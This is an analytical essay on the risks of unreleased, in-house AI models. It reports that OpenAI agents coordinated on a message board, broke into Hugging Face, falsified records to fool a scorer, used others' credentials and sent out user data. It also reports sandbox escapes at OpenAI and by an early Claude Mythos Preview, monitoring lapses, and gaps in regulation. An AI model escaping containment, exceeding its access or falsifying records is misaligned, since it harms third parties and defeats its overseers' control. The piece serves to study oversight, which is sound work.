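The models are equally likely to attack in the first row of the table, but in the last row the research model is 57 times as likely to. How long each model could work per run is also unpublished. If each model had 10,000 runs but the research model worked ten times as long in each, it would be 19 times as likely to attack per run but only about twice as likely per hour of work.

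Agents that found the message board can be roughly compared without the launch numbers. If the research model accounted for 95% of all 700 attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for 5%, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack (665 of 1,074), compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's (35 of 122). The second figure is uncertain, since a true share of 4% or 6% of attackers would change it to 23% or 34%. Agents with larger budgets also had more time to join. Still, the comparison suggests that the research model was more prone to attack once it had found the board, by a factor closer to two than to 19.

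Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling, did several of the same things on a smaller scale, so this kind of conduct does not require an unreleased model. One agent repeated another agent's break-in and ran code on a Hugging Face production server, though the server blocked its attempts to go further. Another read ten protected rows from a dataset used for evaluating models.

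An unreleased model could be more dangerous because it is more capable than any released model, because its training is unfinished, or because its developer watches it less closely, and each of these causes would need a different remedy.

### Greater ability

Developers usually have stronger models than the public does. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk from agents used inside those companies. But the lead can be small. Anthropic has an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Model 2 as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

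Any danger that comes from a model's ability alone will reach customers once the model is released. OpenAI expects that before long many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will match the abilities seen in July. If so, tests of unreleased models give early warning of a danger that will soon be widespread.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer acting on such notice. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the year's incidents, that Anthropic held the model back from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organizations for defensive security work.

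Anthropic's system card for the model describes a test of an earlier version in which a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded at both. Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

According to the same system card, these earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, which had already been released. Anthropic still thought Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any model it had released. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

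Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. The expected harm is

expected harm = number of runs × chance of misconduct per run × average harm when it happens.

If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm over the same number of runs is five times as large. A developer that tracked only the rate of misconduct would conclude that the new model was safer.

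Few people can use an unreleased model, so it usually runs fewer times than a released one, which lowers the risk. But a developer can launch a great many runs with few users. A small number of OpenAI's staff used the internal research model, yet it powered about 1,000 of the agents on the July message board.

### Unfinished training

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also provides some evidence that unfinished training matters. The most severe incidents involved versions that came before some of Anthropic's most effective training against such behavior, so the versions that staff and a few outside pilot users had first behaved worse than the one Anthropic announced.

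An escape at OpenAI in September fits the same pattern. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model was given the task of searching for information in a restricted training environment. After its search tool and other attempts failed, it got around the network limits and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI reported that the rewards in that training run already penalized such escapes. The penalty may have been too weak, or further training might have removed the behavior. OpenAI will not restart the run, and plans a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

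"Unfinished" is a poor description of the model behind the July attack, though. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests it was a half-trained version of a product. METR understood that it had not been trained to comply with every request or built to demonstrate dangerous tendencies. Because OpenAI removed part of METR's description of the model, outsiders can't tell what safety training it had received.

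Unreleased models may also behave worse than released ones because developers choose the better-behaved models for release. Suppose a developer trains five models in the same way and releases the best behaved. The four it keeps back will behave worse on average, even if all five completed their training. Users would then have good reason to trust released models more, but the developer's own systems would be exposed to the models it chose not to release.

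However, released models, whose training was finished, have also misbehaved badly. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during an outside test.

### Three warnings before the attack

Of the ways that being unreleased might add to the danger, weaker oversight has the strongest evidence. OpenAI had three chances to discover what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face.

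In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On May 26, in an unrelated research run, agents found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to set up a repository and an application there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the break-in Hugging Face later disclosed, but agents were already using other people's accounts on the site.

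On June 27 the on-call team let an ExploitGym run continue after a security alert, even though responders had found agents using a shared software service to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. Agents had obtained administrator access to the service the day before and kept using it until OpenAI took the service offline.

That happened on July 5, after the agents had overloaded it. By the next day, responders had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Testing resumed on July 7.

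Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. Failure to act is the better description of June 27, since the responders had correctly worked out what was happening. By July 5, this knowledge had not reached the people deciding whether to restart. OpenAI accepts slightly different amounts of blame in its two August documents, writing in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

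OpenAI's monitoring before July suggests that the speed of the response depended more on the kind of work the agents were doing than on whether the model had been released. OpenAI monitored most of the agents its staff used for programming but none of those in the July tests, even the ones running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using behind OpenAI's usual filters.

A lapse at Anthropic also had more to do with who was using the models than with whether they were released. The company had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

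Keeping a model in-house creates some problems. An unreleased model typically runs on its developer's own network, close to the systems meant to control it, whereas a customer's agent normally would not. Axios reported that agents inside OpenAI were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

A developer may also lose track of a research model more easily than of a product with paying users. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. They later found one more version, which had been getting little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

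### New reviews and a second pause

By September, the missed warnings were clearly part of a larger problem. Parekh relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitoring. Some happened while testers were trying to make models misbehave, and others happened in the real world. Because the total combines the two, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are.

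Work on unreleased models can affect people who have no access to those models and don't know they exist. OpenAI reported dozens of cases in which agents sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and OpenAI said it could not notify those users. An independent report found that OpenAI agents had accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and had bypassed a filter that was blocking them.

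OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in late July. After the escape on September 20, it paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its newest generation of models, but kept ChatGPT and its other products online. OpenAI evidently considered its internal work the more urgent risk, although shutting down products would also have cost it far more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security improvements OpenAI made after July had not been enough.

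OpenAI's safeguards partly worked. Its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, far faster than in July. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run by hand, and TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed. In August, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this escape counted as that severe, they missed the target by about two hours. A delay of that length could matter, because the attack on Hugging Face escalated within hours.

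### Who has to assess an unreleased model

Most rules for AI developers focus on release, but several now cover models that stay inside the company. They include California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that applies to the largest developers, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own frameworks, and Anthropic produced its *Risk Report* (2026) under a similar policy.

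| Rule | What it asks for before release | Who receives the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, with a review before extensive internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, which gets summaries, normally every three months |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout development, and a full report before the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office |
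| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Safeguards during development for models with "Critical" abilities, and before deployment for those with "High" abilities | OpenAI's own safety group and leadership |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | A safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Google DeepMind |
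| Anthropic's policy | A review before internal deployment, and regular risk reports that also cover unreleased models | The public, with some passages removed |

SB 53 is the only one of these that legally requires a developer to tell a government about risks from internal use. It covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's control and the risk that a model will carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But it only counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The summaries developers submit are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may never see them.

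The July attack may not have counted as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The July agents falsified parts of their records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could also dispute whether the falsification showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law requires.

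The EU code has a different gap, because it requires a full report only when a model goes on the market. Signatories agree to keep assessing risk during development, with lighter tests at chosen points, but the AI Act itself largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer that never intends to sell a model may therefore never have to write a full report on it.

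Rules about internal use also fit the July case badly because OpenAI was testing the model and had hardly begun to use it. With so few staff involved, it is doubtful that the model was in "extensive" internal use, a term SB 53 does not define. The harm occurred during a test that OpenAI was running to assess danger, so a duty to test models before using them would not have prevented it and might have required that test. There was no check on whether the test itself was safe to run, given what staff had seen in May and June.

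OpenAI's new internal rules come closer to filling this gap. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and evaluation with tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all work with tools. These rules depend on what a model can do, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has also promised alignment tests for models that it uses only internally or to train other models. But OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them.

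So far, governments have mostly acted after the event. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the attack, and that other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### Outside review of Anthropic's internal models

Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14 and covering the period up to July 15, assesses a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Its main analysis of misalignment treats this model, called Model 2, together with Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It also argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in some contexts, is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. If Anthropic is right, rules that apply only at release come too late for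 most of that risk.

METR has reviewed two parts of the report. Its October review accepted the low rating for misalignment, with reservations. The review also drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The terms of that review allowed Anthropic to veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the changes METR made in response to its comments were minor and did not affect the conclusions. METR agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and it expects different terms in future.

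METR had much more access for a second review in November, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. Anthropic could remove non-public information from this review too, though METR had the right to disclose any such removal.

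In both cases METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but was less confident about the warning systems. This reservation is serious because a company testing an unreleased model has no customer reports to alert it when its own monitoring fails. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would have required Anthropic to invite METR to examine a model it never intended to sell.
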